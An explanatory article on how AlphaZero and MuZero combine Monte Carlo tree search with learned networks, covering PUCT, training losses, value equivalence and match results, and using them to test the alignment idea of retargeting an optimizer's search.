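# AlphaZero and MuZero: explicit search over learned value functions, and what it shows about optimizers

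## What are AlphaZero and MuZero, and what are they a test of?

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each combines a neural network, which learns from a very large number of played games, with a tree search, a hand-written procedure that works through possible continuations before every move. AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead of the rules to predict what follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go,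 Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the previous best average score across 57 Atari video games.

The two programs are also relevant to what makes a system an optimizer, a question in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend). One answer is that an optimizer contains a search that somebody could redirect to a different objective without making it less competent. AlphaZero and MuZero both contain a search, and DeepMind has published how it works, so researchers can check that answer against a real case.

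### Chess as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. In a game of chess where the agent plays White, the state is everything that affects how the game can continue, including where the pieces stand, who may still castle, and how often the position has already occurred, since a third repetition makes a draw. An action is a legal move. After each action the environment, which here is the opponent together with the rules, puts the agent in a new state and returns a reward. In AlphaZero's version of chess the reward is 0 until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Many Atari games give points during play.

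People easily confuse reward with objective. The objective is what the designers want the agent to score highly on, such as winning at chess, and the reward is the number that represents that objective in training. A designer who preferred short games could leave the rules of chess unchanged and change only the rewards, giving +1 for a win within thirty moves and +0.5 for a slower one.

A policy gives a probability to each action available in a state. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a state if the agent goes on playing as it does. For chess this comes to

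v(s) ≈ E[z | s],

where s is the position, z is the final result and E stands for the average over the ways the game might go. If the agent wins from some position half the time, draws 40% of the time and loses 10%, the value is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and puts out both quantities at once: a probability for each legal move, called the policy prior because it comes before any search, and a value. The trained network can play on its own, for instance by always choosing the most probable move. Players of this kind, with no tree search, go by the name of raw networks.

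Tree search adds lookahead. Suppose White can capture a knight with the queen, and the value function rates the resulting position at +0.6. A search tries Black's replies, then White's answers to each, and so on, forming a tree of possible continuations. If one reply traps the queen, the positions further down that branch score badly and the rating of the capture falls. Searching the complete tree would show whether the capture is good, but for games like chess and Go the tree is far too large. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo on his own, says that Go has 361 possible first moves and that a fully played-out game lasts about 300 moves. The naive tree then has something like 361^300 paths, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

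Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) therefore grows a small part of the tree, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the existing tree, favouring those that have scored well, those with a high policy prior and those that earlier simulations have seldom tried. It stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called the leaf. The value function scores the leaf, except that AlphaZero uses the game's actual result if the game has ended there. The search then uses this score to update every move on the path, so that each move's value is the average score of the simulations that passed through it. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. In matches it plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

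The network's two outputs make the search tree smaller. The policy prior reduces its breadth, because most legal moves get almost no probability and the search rarely explores them. The value function reduces its depth, because a simulation can stop after a few moves and use the network's estimate instead of playing the game out. Jang regards this as the core idea of AlphaGo. It also means that in the opening and middlegame, nearly every score in the tree comes from the network and very few come from an actual checkmate.

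### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the first of the line, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts. According to Jang, its search evaluated a leaf by averaging the value function's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped both the human games and the quick playouts, and learned only from games against itself.

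AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018, removed most of what was particular to Go. AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from every one played, because a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. DeepMind had also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, whereas AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that the random noise that encourages exploration was scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero still had some built-in knowledge. Its network's input has the grid layout of the board, and its search has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to generate new positions, recognise the end of a game and score the result. DeepMind also trained a separate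 network for each game, so the paper's "single algorithm" is a single training procedure, and the network trained on chess cannot play Go.

MuZero followed in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2020. It replaced the known rules in the search with a learned model, a network that predicts what follows an action. A DeepMind (2020) chart of this history shows human data, domain knowledge and known rules dropping out in turn until MuZero needs none of them. That slightly overstates the change, because Schrittwieser and colleagues still filtered out illegal moves in the current board position, where the environment can supply the list, though not deeper in the search tree.

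### A search that could be pointed elsewhere

AlphaZero and MuZero test an idea from "Just Retarget the Search", a strategy for aligning AI systems that John Wentworth (2022) proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The strategy assumes that a capable network will have an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that training will have produced a general-purpose search inside the network, a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a good plan for achieving it. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools, meaning methods for working out what the parts of a network compute, would then locate the concept and the search, and make the concept the search's goal.

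This is appealing because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which a network trained on one objective ends up pursuing another. Wentworth acknowledges that somebody still has to choose the right target, and he would not trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Either assumption might also be false.

The proposal is based on an ideal planner with three separable parts: a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to, a search procedure that uses the model to compare courses of action, and an objective that scores the outcomes. A navigation app comes close to this, with a map, a method for finding routes and a destination. When the driver enters a new destination, the app navigates there just as well, without any change to its map or route-finding method. Retargeting means giving a system a new objective while keeping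 its competence. The less that has to be changed or retrained to do this, the more retargetable the system is.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described one version of such a planner, which runs the path-finding method A* over a set of abstract states, a way to predict the next state from an action, and a goal function. He also pointed out that A* depends on a heuristic, which the three-part picture leaves out. The heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, and A* uses these estimates to choose where to search first. Without a good heuristic, searching a large space is too slow to be useful. Shah objected that a new goal also requires a new heuristic, and that it is unclear where the new one would come from, since powerful heuristics are so specific to their goals.

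Wentworth replied that there are general methods for producing heuristics. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a usable heuristic for the real maze, whatever the start and finish. He expected heuristics to depend largely on the environment and only a little on the goal. Shah was not persuaded that this holds for a planner that only ever has one goal, because training would strongly favor shortcuts that serve only that goal.

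Another commenter used chess as an example in the dispute. Stockfish combines a search, which could in principle be pointed at a different goal, with highly specialised heuristics that only help with winning. If the goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win would not help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take an entirely separate learning process.

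An important difference between the maze and the chess engine is whether the heuristic takes the goal as an input. Straight-line distance does, so a new destination gives a new heuristic with no extra work. A chess evaluation takes only a position and returns a number, and what that number estimates was fixed when somebody wrote or trained the evaluation.

### Why these two agents make a good test

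Arguments about retargeting tend to stall on whether trained networks contain a search at all. Shah thought that the systems that matter probably would not contain one. *Searching for Search* (2022), a forum post on what to look for inside a network, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". AlphaZero and MuZero avoid this problem because programmers wrote their search, so nobody has to find it with interpretability tools. The papers give its equations, and an observer can follow every simulation from the current position to the leaf and back.

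A value function and a policy prior steer AlphaZero's search, and both were trained under one scoring scheme. The value function learned to predict game results, and the policy prior learned to imitate the moves the search favored. The objective is therefore present in the rule that scores finished games, the value function and the policy prior. Of these, a programmer could quickly rewrite only the rule. MuZero's search takes all its rewards and values from the network instead of the rule, even at positions where the real game would already be over.

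A small change of objective shows the difficulty. Suppose a chess player must win the last game of a tournament, so a draw is worth no more than a loss. From one position AlphaZero would win 20% of its games and draw the rest, which gives a value of 0.2. From another it would win 60% and lose 40%, which also gives 0.2. The second position is three times as good for this player, but the value function returns the same number for both, and no rescaling of that number can separate them. The programmer could change the rule for finished games so that draws count as losses, and the search would then correctly score every finished game it reached. At all other leaves it would still use estimates made for the old objective.

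This test is limited because DeepMind trained each agent on a single objective, the condition under which Shah expected goal-specific shortcuts, and neither agent receives a description of its objective as an input. If the agents turn out to be hard to retarget, that is evidence against the view that having a search is enough to make a system retargetable. It is much weaker evidence against Wentworth's own expectation, which concerned systems whose search already serves many different subgoals while solving a problem.

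How hard AlphaZero and MuZero are to retarget depends first on how much of their skill comes from the network and how much from the search. If the raw network is already strong and the search adds only a little, most of the skill would be lost under a new objective. If the search contributes most of the skill, more of it might transfer. Retargeting could take anything from editing one rule to repeating the 44 million games of self-play used to train AlphaZero at chess. If it takes a lot of retraining, then either a program that plays superhuman chess by searching for good moves is not an optimizer, or optimizers should not be defined by their capacity to take on a new objective.

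## How does AlphaZero choose a move and learn from its own games?

AlphaZero uses a search to pick each move, and during training its network also learns from the search results. The search is almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes step by step.

### One simulation, step by step

For every legal move a in a position s of the search tree, the program stores four numbers:

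- P(s,a), the policy prior, which the network gave when the search first reached s
- N(s,a), the visit count, meaning how many simulations have gone through this move
- W(s,a), the sum of the values those simulations brought back
- Q(s,a) = W(s,a) / N(s,a), the average of those values

A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the current position, it takes the move with the highest score under a rule that researchers call PUCT:

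score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The simulation then applies the same rule at each position it reaches until it leaves the known tree.

Q(s,a) is higher for moves that have scored well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior. Each visit to a move raises 1 + N(s,a) and shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to other moves raise √N(s) and slowly increase it, so the search eventually returns to a move it has neglected. Over many simulations the bonuses shrink, and the choice depends mostly on Q.

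The early simulations depend on how N(s) is counted and how unvisited moves are scored. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, define N(s) as visits to the position, including the one that added it to the tree, so N(s) is one more than the total visits to its moves. The AlphaGo Zero paper counts only the visits to the moves. Read literally, that makes every bonus zero at the first selection, so the prior cannot break the tie. AlphaZero sets the Q of an unvisited move to 0, the value of a draw, so untried moves look better than tried ones in a losing position and worse in a winning one.

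The program then expands the tree by adding the leaf, and evaluates the leaf by running the network on it once. It stores the network's prior for each move from there, with a visit count of zero. The leaf's value, v, is the network's estimate or, if the game is over, the actual result. AlphaGo Zero runs several simulations in parallel and temporarily counts each unfinished one as a loss, which steers the others onto different paths.

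In the last step, backup, the program goes back along the path and, for every move on it, adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recalculates Q. It flips the sign of v at each level, because a position worth +0.6 to Black is worth −0.6 to White. The rule is the same for both players' moves, so the search assumes an opponent with the same network and search method.

Since Q is an average, one terrible reply can make a good move look bad for a while. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a one-player game in which going left ends the game with a reward of 1 and going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. If the search splits its simulations evenly between those two branches, going right averages −0.5 and looks worse than going left. PUCT instead sends more and more simulations to the branch worth 2, so the average for going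 right climbs towards 2. Frankston and Howard's variant of the search, which reweights the branches by their values, estimated the value of going right at 1.98 after about 1,000 simulations and gave it 98.4% of the final probability.

### Three moves, ten simulations

A small example shows how the prior and the values interact. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors P of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each move leads to a leaf with a fixed value for the player to move, which is 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for C. B is therefore the best move, but A has the highest prior. The constant c is 1.5, so each move's bonus is 1.5 · P · √(1 + total visits) / (1 + visits).

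| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A (tie) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.34 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.37 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
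| 8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 | B | 3, 5, 0 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.45 | A | 4, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.47 | B | 4, 6, 0 |

The prior alone decides the first simulation. A and B tie at the second. If the program had chosen B there, the visits would still have been 2, 2, 0 after four simulations, and the rest of the table would be the same. Once a simulation gives B a value of 0.4, B takes the lead, but the search keeps returning to A because of its high prior.

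C gets no visits in the first ten simulations. Its bonus grows from 0.15 to 0.47, which is still too small for the search to choose it. C's first visit comes at the fifteenth or sixteenth simulation, depending on how the program breaks another tie. Until then the search has no information about C's value, so the first ten simulations would have gone the same way even if C were a certain win, worth +1.

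A search of normal size can overturn AlphaZero's early preference for a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues' journal article on AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, follows one position from a game against Stockfish as the search grows from 100 to a million simulations. AlphaZero considered pushing its c-pawn but eventually pushed its d-pawn.

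### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the current position into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the program favors the most visited move. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, so in the example A gets 40% and B gets 60%. At τ = 0.5 B rises to 69%, and its probability approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game so that the games would vary, and then played the most visited move. After each move it kept the part of the tree below the new position, including the visit counts.

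A move with a tiny prior might never get a simulation, so in training games the program adds further variety by mixing random noise into the priors at the current position. The network's prior gets a weight of 75% and the noise 25%. In the example, noise of 0.8 on C would raise its prior from 0.1 to 0.275. Search can still reject the move if it turns out to be bad.

### What the network learns from a finished game

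Each position in a finished training game gives one example with three parts: the position s, the search probabilities π, and the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. For the same position the network puts out its own move probabilities p and its own value v. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Training adjusts the value function to minimize (z − v)², the squared gap between the actual result z and the predicted result v. The mean result minimizes the average squared error, so v estimates the expected result and does not show how likely a draw is. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network that predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, although the search still reduces them to a single number, the win probability minus the loss probability.

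The middle term trains the policy prior. It is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities π and the network's probabilities p, and it is smallest when p equals π. In the example, the search returned 0.4, 0.6 and 0 where the network had given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is therefore 0.93 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.67 for a perfect match. Training shifts probability from A and C towards B, so the next search in a similar position will begin closer to the right answer. The final term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

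AlphaZero's search produces a new set of move probabilities to learn from at every position, but each game produces only one result. Trudeau and Bowling argue that having so few results slows the training of the value function. In their variant, Go-Exploit, many training games start from positions saved from earlier games. These games are shorter, so the same amount of play produces more independent results. In Connect Four and on a small 9×9 Go board, Go-Exploit learned from fewer examples than standard AlphaZero.

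### Why the loop is a form of policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classic method for finding a good policy by alternating two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value of each state under the current policy. Policy improvement then uses those values to choose better actions, which gives a new policy to evaluate.

AlphaZero's search improves on the network's prior. In the example, a player who picked moves according to the prior would score 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.10 on average, while one who followed the visit counts would score 0.24. AlphaZero then trains the network to match the visit counts. It also trains the value function to predict the results of its self-play games. Because the program chose its moves in those games by search, the value function learns how well it does from each position when it uses search. The next round of games starts with a better prior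 and with values that describe a stronger player.

This kind of policy iteration is approximate because the network does not copy the search probabilities exactly and the values come from a finite sample of games. The improvement step can also fail. Trudeau and Bowling point out that search improves the policy only as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. Search also needs enough simulations. In the example, the first two simulations both visit A, which is worth 0, so a player who followed the visit counts at that point would do worse than one who followed the raw prior.

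*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that addresses this second weakness. It draws candidate moves from the prior and divides the simulations among them in rounds, dropping the weaker candidates after each round. It trains the prior on the moves' estimated values instead of their visit counts, using the value function to estimate the values of unvisited moves. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Danihelka and colleagues (2022) showed that this construction improves on the prior, which is unusual among MCTS variants.

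AlphaGo Zero started this loop from random play. After 3 hours it played like a human beginner, focusing greedily on capturing stones. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player, using the same kind of search, overtook it within 24 hours. Each round of search gives the self-taught network something better to imitate, while a network trained only to imitate fixed examples has no such way to improve on them.

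DeepMind simplified this schedule for AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. AlphaZero skips this test and always generates training games with its latest network.

### What the visit counts optimize

PUCT looks like a rule of thumb, and its designers did write it by hand. But Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts it produces approximate the solution to a definite optimization problem. The problem is to choose a probability y(a) for each move so as to maximise

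Σ_a y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value a player would get by choosing moves with probabilities y. KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)) measures how far y has moved away from the prior. It is zero when the two match and grows without limit as y neglects a move that the prior favours. This is what makes the problem "regularized": a penalty holds the solution near a reference point. The weight of the penalty is

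λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a short search stays close to the prior and a long one follows the values.

Frankston and Howard give a short derivation of why PUCT leads there. Without the "1 +" in the denominator, a move's PUCT score equals Q(a) plus a small weight times P(a) divided by the move's share of the visits. This is also the slope of the quantity to be maximised, meaning the rate at which it would rise if y(a) increased. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum can only be at a point where all the slopes are equal; otherwise, moving probability from a move with a lower slope to one with a higher slope would raise the total. PUCT always gives the next simulation to the move with the highest score, which increases that move's share and lowers its score,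 so the scores even out over repeated simulations.

In the example, λ is about 0.38 after ten simulations (using √11, to match the bonus in the table). The exact solution then gives 38% to A, 57% to B and 5% to C, close to the visit shares of 40%, 60% and 0%. With 800 simulations, as in AlphaZero's training, the exact solution would give 7.6% to A, 91.5% to B and 0.9% to C. Even with that many simulations and perfectly known values, A would get nine times as much probability as C, mainly because its prior was six times as high.

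Grill and colleagues also tested whether using the exact solution instead of the visit counts matters in practice. They took a scaled-down MuZero playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, and replaced the visit counts with the exact solution inside the tree, in the choice of action and in the training targets. With 5 simulations per move, this version learned faster and scored much higher. Most of the gain came from the better training targets, since five visits can only give probabilities in multiples of one fifth. The two versions reached comparable scores from about 24 simulations upwards, although on some other Atari games the exact solution was still clearly better at 50. These results fit the theory, in which the visit counts are a rounded version of the solution and the rounding matters less as the search grows.

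AlphaZero's search maximises a compromise between the estimated value Q, which comes mostly from the value function, and closeness to a prior learned in earlier training. If a programmer gave the search a new objective by changing only the values, the old prior would still bias its choice of moves.

### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored a position by adding up handcrafted features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights its developers had tuned. It combined this evaluation with alpha-beta search, which finds the best line assuming both sides choose their best replies, and skips branches that cannot change the answer. Its evaluation was very fast, and according to the journal article, Stockfish examined 60 million positions per second while AlphaZero examined 60,000.

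The first match, in the 2017 preprint, had 100 games with one minute per move. For the journal article, DeepMind played 1,000 games under conditions closer to a tournament's, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship, and AlphaZero ran on a similar machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

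AlphaZero evaluated fewer positions per second than Stockfish but did not necessarily use less computation, because each evaluation ran a large neural network on hardware that Stockfish could not use. AlphaZero also did much of its computation before the match, in about nine hours of chess training. During that time, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated games and 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one. AlphaZero passed Stockfish's strength after four hours of training. Stockfish had no comparable training run, because human experts had refined programs of its type over decades.

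The same method won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero achieved the Go result even though, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it got no extra training data from the symmetries of the board.

By September 2026, a strong player could be trained with much less computation. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess program from random weights in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million completed games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. With 100,000 simulations per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less, it won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19 against Stockfish 13. However, Braun limited Stockfish to 200,000 positions per move, a tiny fraction of what it examined each second in its match against AlphaZero, so the result does not show that his program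 is as strong as the 2018 AlphaZero.

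## What does MuZero change by learning its own model of the game?

MuZero's search uses a learned model instead of the rules, so designers can apply it where nobody has written an exact simulator. MuZero trains this model together with the value function and policy prior, on the same rewards.

### Searching without a board

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

- Representation, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns the observations up to move t into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands in for the current position.
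- Dynamics, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- Prediction, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), returns a policy prior and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

The index t counts real moves and k counts imagined ones. In Atari, h receives the last 32 screen images, each 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, and the last 32 actions. It compresses the images' 884,736 colour values, together with the actions, into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. In chess, h receives the last 100 board positions, because the network needs a long history to predict draws correctly.

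The program runs h once for each real move. Every simulation then starts at s⁰ and follows the PUCT rule down the tree. When it takes an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that hidden state, g computes the next hidden state and f evaluates it. The search never constructs a future board or screen image. Each simulation runs g and f at most once, so the search takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's.

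Atari games give points during play, so the backup step has to add the predicted rewards to the leaf's value. It also gives later rewards less weight by applying a discount γ slightly below 1. Suppose the model predicts 10 points for the first action and none for the second, and the leaf has a value of 50. With γ = 0.997, as in Atari, this simulation scores the first action at 10 + 0 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7. Scores this large would far outweigh PUCT's exploration bonus, so MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values found so far in the tree.

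When the search continues past the end of a game, it still relies on the network's values. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that every action leads back to, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

### The loss over five steps

For each training example, the program draws a position from a stored game and computes s⁰. It then applies g five times, using the moves that the agent actually played next. It does not feed in the observations from those later moves. At each step it compares the network's three predictions with what happened:

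l(θ) = Σ_k [ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K = 5. The target u is the real reward, z is the value target, and π is the set of search probabilities from that point in the game. The functions lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the gap between a prediction and its target. In board games MuZero uses AlphaZero's squared error for the value and leaves out the reward term, since there are no rewards before the end of the game. MuZero trains h, g and f together by passing the errors back through all five steps, so h learns to produce hidden states that g and f can use.

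In board games z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so there MuZero uses an n-step target with n = 10:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

The last term, ν, is the value the search gave to the position n steps later. After ten steps, the discount has only reduced its weight to about 0.97. If the agent scores nothing in those ten steps, the whole target comes from the agent's own estimate. In chess every value target is the real result of a game, while in Atari many targets reflect real points only through a chain of such estimates.

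The same paper describes a variant, called reanalyse, that gets more training out of each game. Stored search probabilities go out of date as the network improves, so the program searches old positions again with the latest network. The recorded actions and rewards stay the same, but the new search gives a better policy to imitate. The variant used these fresh policy targets in 80% of training updates. Its value targets also came from a recent copy of the network and looked only five steps ahead.

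### What the hidden state leaves out

MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the next observation. A hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen, and s¹ doesn't have to match the hidden state that h would compute from the real next position. Many earlier agents that planned with a learned model trained the model to reconstruct the true state or the full observations. In Atari, reconstruction uses much of a network's capacity on details that may not affect play, and planning over whole images takes too much computation.

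A model can therefore be wrong about the board and still give the search the right numbers. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined this property exactly. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here π is a policy, A is the action it picks in state s, S′ is the next state, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. A learned model has its own rewards and next states, so it has its own version of the operator. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if the two operators give the same result for every policy in Π, every function in V and every state.

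Take two simplified chess endgames, X and Y. In both, White can either give checkmate or repeat the position for a draw, but White has three spare pawns in X and none in Y. Suppose that a move from an earlier position, W, really leads to X, while the model predicts that it leads to Y. The move brings no reward and chess has no discount, so the real operator scores it as v(X) and the model's operator scores it as v(Y). Whether the model may merge the two positions depends on which functions are in V:

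| Function v | v(X) | v(Y) | Can the model merge X and Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result if White gives mate 90% of the time in both | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Expected result if White gives mate in X and draws in Y | 1 | 0 | No |
| Number of White's pawns | 3 | 0 | No |

The set of policies also matters, because the model's predictions after that move are unconstrained if no policy in Π ever plays it from W.

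Each policy or function added to the sets gives the model more equations to satisfy, so the class of value-equivalent models shrinks or stays the same. The true model always satisfies the equations, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, it is the only model that does. If the network cannot represent the true model, no model is left. Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly the class shrinks. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, 180 numbers are needed to specify the transition probabilities. Requiring value equivalence for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of those numbers free. With the same two policies and ten independent functions, none are free.

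*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the separate choice of functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the real environment. The class of such models also shrinks as the set of policies grows, but it usually contains many models even when the set includes every policy. One such model of a small grid world allowed diagonal steps that the real grid did not, but its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value. The paper proves that planning in a model gives an optimal policy if the model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

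MuZero's training does not meet that condition. Using a simplified version of its loss and a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing the loss also reduces a bound on the model's value errors for the agent's current policy. But search is useful because it tries moves that the current policy would rarely play, and the result gives no guarantee about those moves. When the researchers also trained the model on value functions from past policies, median performance across 57 Atari games improved slightly but significantly.

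Even the stronger guarantee applies only to the rewards used in training, because those rewards define the value functions. A model trained on wins and losses can discard the pawns in the example. If somebody later wanted the agent to keep as many pawns as possible, the hidden states in the tree might not contain the information needed to score positions by that goal. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies this way of learning a model in linear control problems, where it is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

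### The results in 2019

With both programs running 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, even though it used 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) per evaluation instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may store useful computation in its hidden states, so that each run of the dynamics function g adds to the analysis of a position.

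On the paper's scale for Atari scores, random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Over the 57 games, MuZero had a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%. The best earlier program, R2D2, which learned without a model, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used 20 billion frames of play per game, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. The reanalyse variant of MuZero used only 200 million frames and reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of play.

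Despite its high average scores, MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Random play also averages zero there, and an agent that never scores gets little information from the reward and value terms of MuZero's loss. Extra search at playing time helped much less in Atari than in Go.

### Successors for chance, large action spaces and small data

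The original MuZero predicts a single next hidden state for each action, which can make its search overvalue moves when chance is involved. Suppose a die roll follows your first move. After a high roll you can attack and win, which is worth +1, and after a low roll you should retreat, which is worth 0. A good player attacks only after high rolls, so every attack in the stored games wins, and the network learns that "first move, then attack" is worth +1. The search then rates the first move at close to +1, although it is worth 0.5, and may prefer it to a safe move worth 0.6. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this bias. It also reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in random environments, partly because the policy prior can steer the search away from the misleading branch.

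Stochastic MuZero, which Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, separates the player's action from the chance event. The action leads to an afterstate, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent has rolled the dice. The search chooses actions with PUCT, and at afterstates it samples an outcome from probabilities the network has learned. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post on the paper, reports that the model learned 21 possible outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, which has no chance events. He also says it beat the best earlier programs at the puzzle game 2048, although those programs had access to the game's simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points and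 describes this as comparable to other learning methods.

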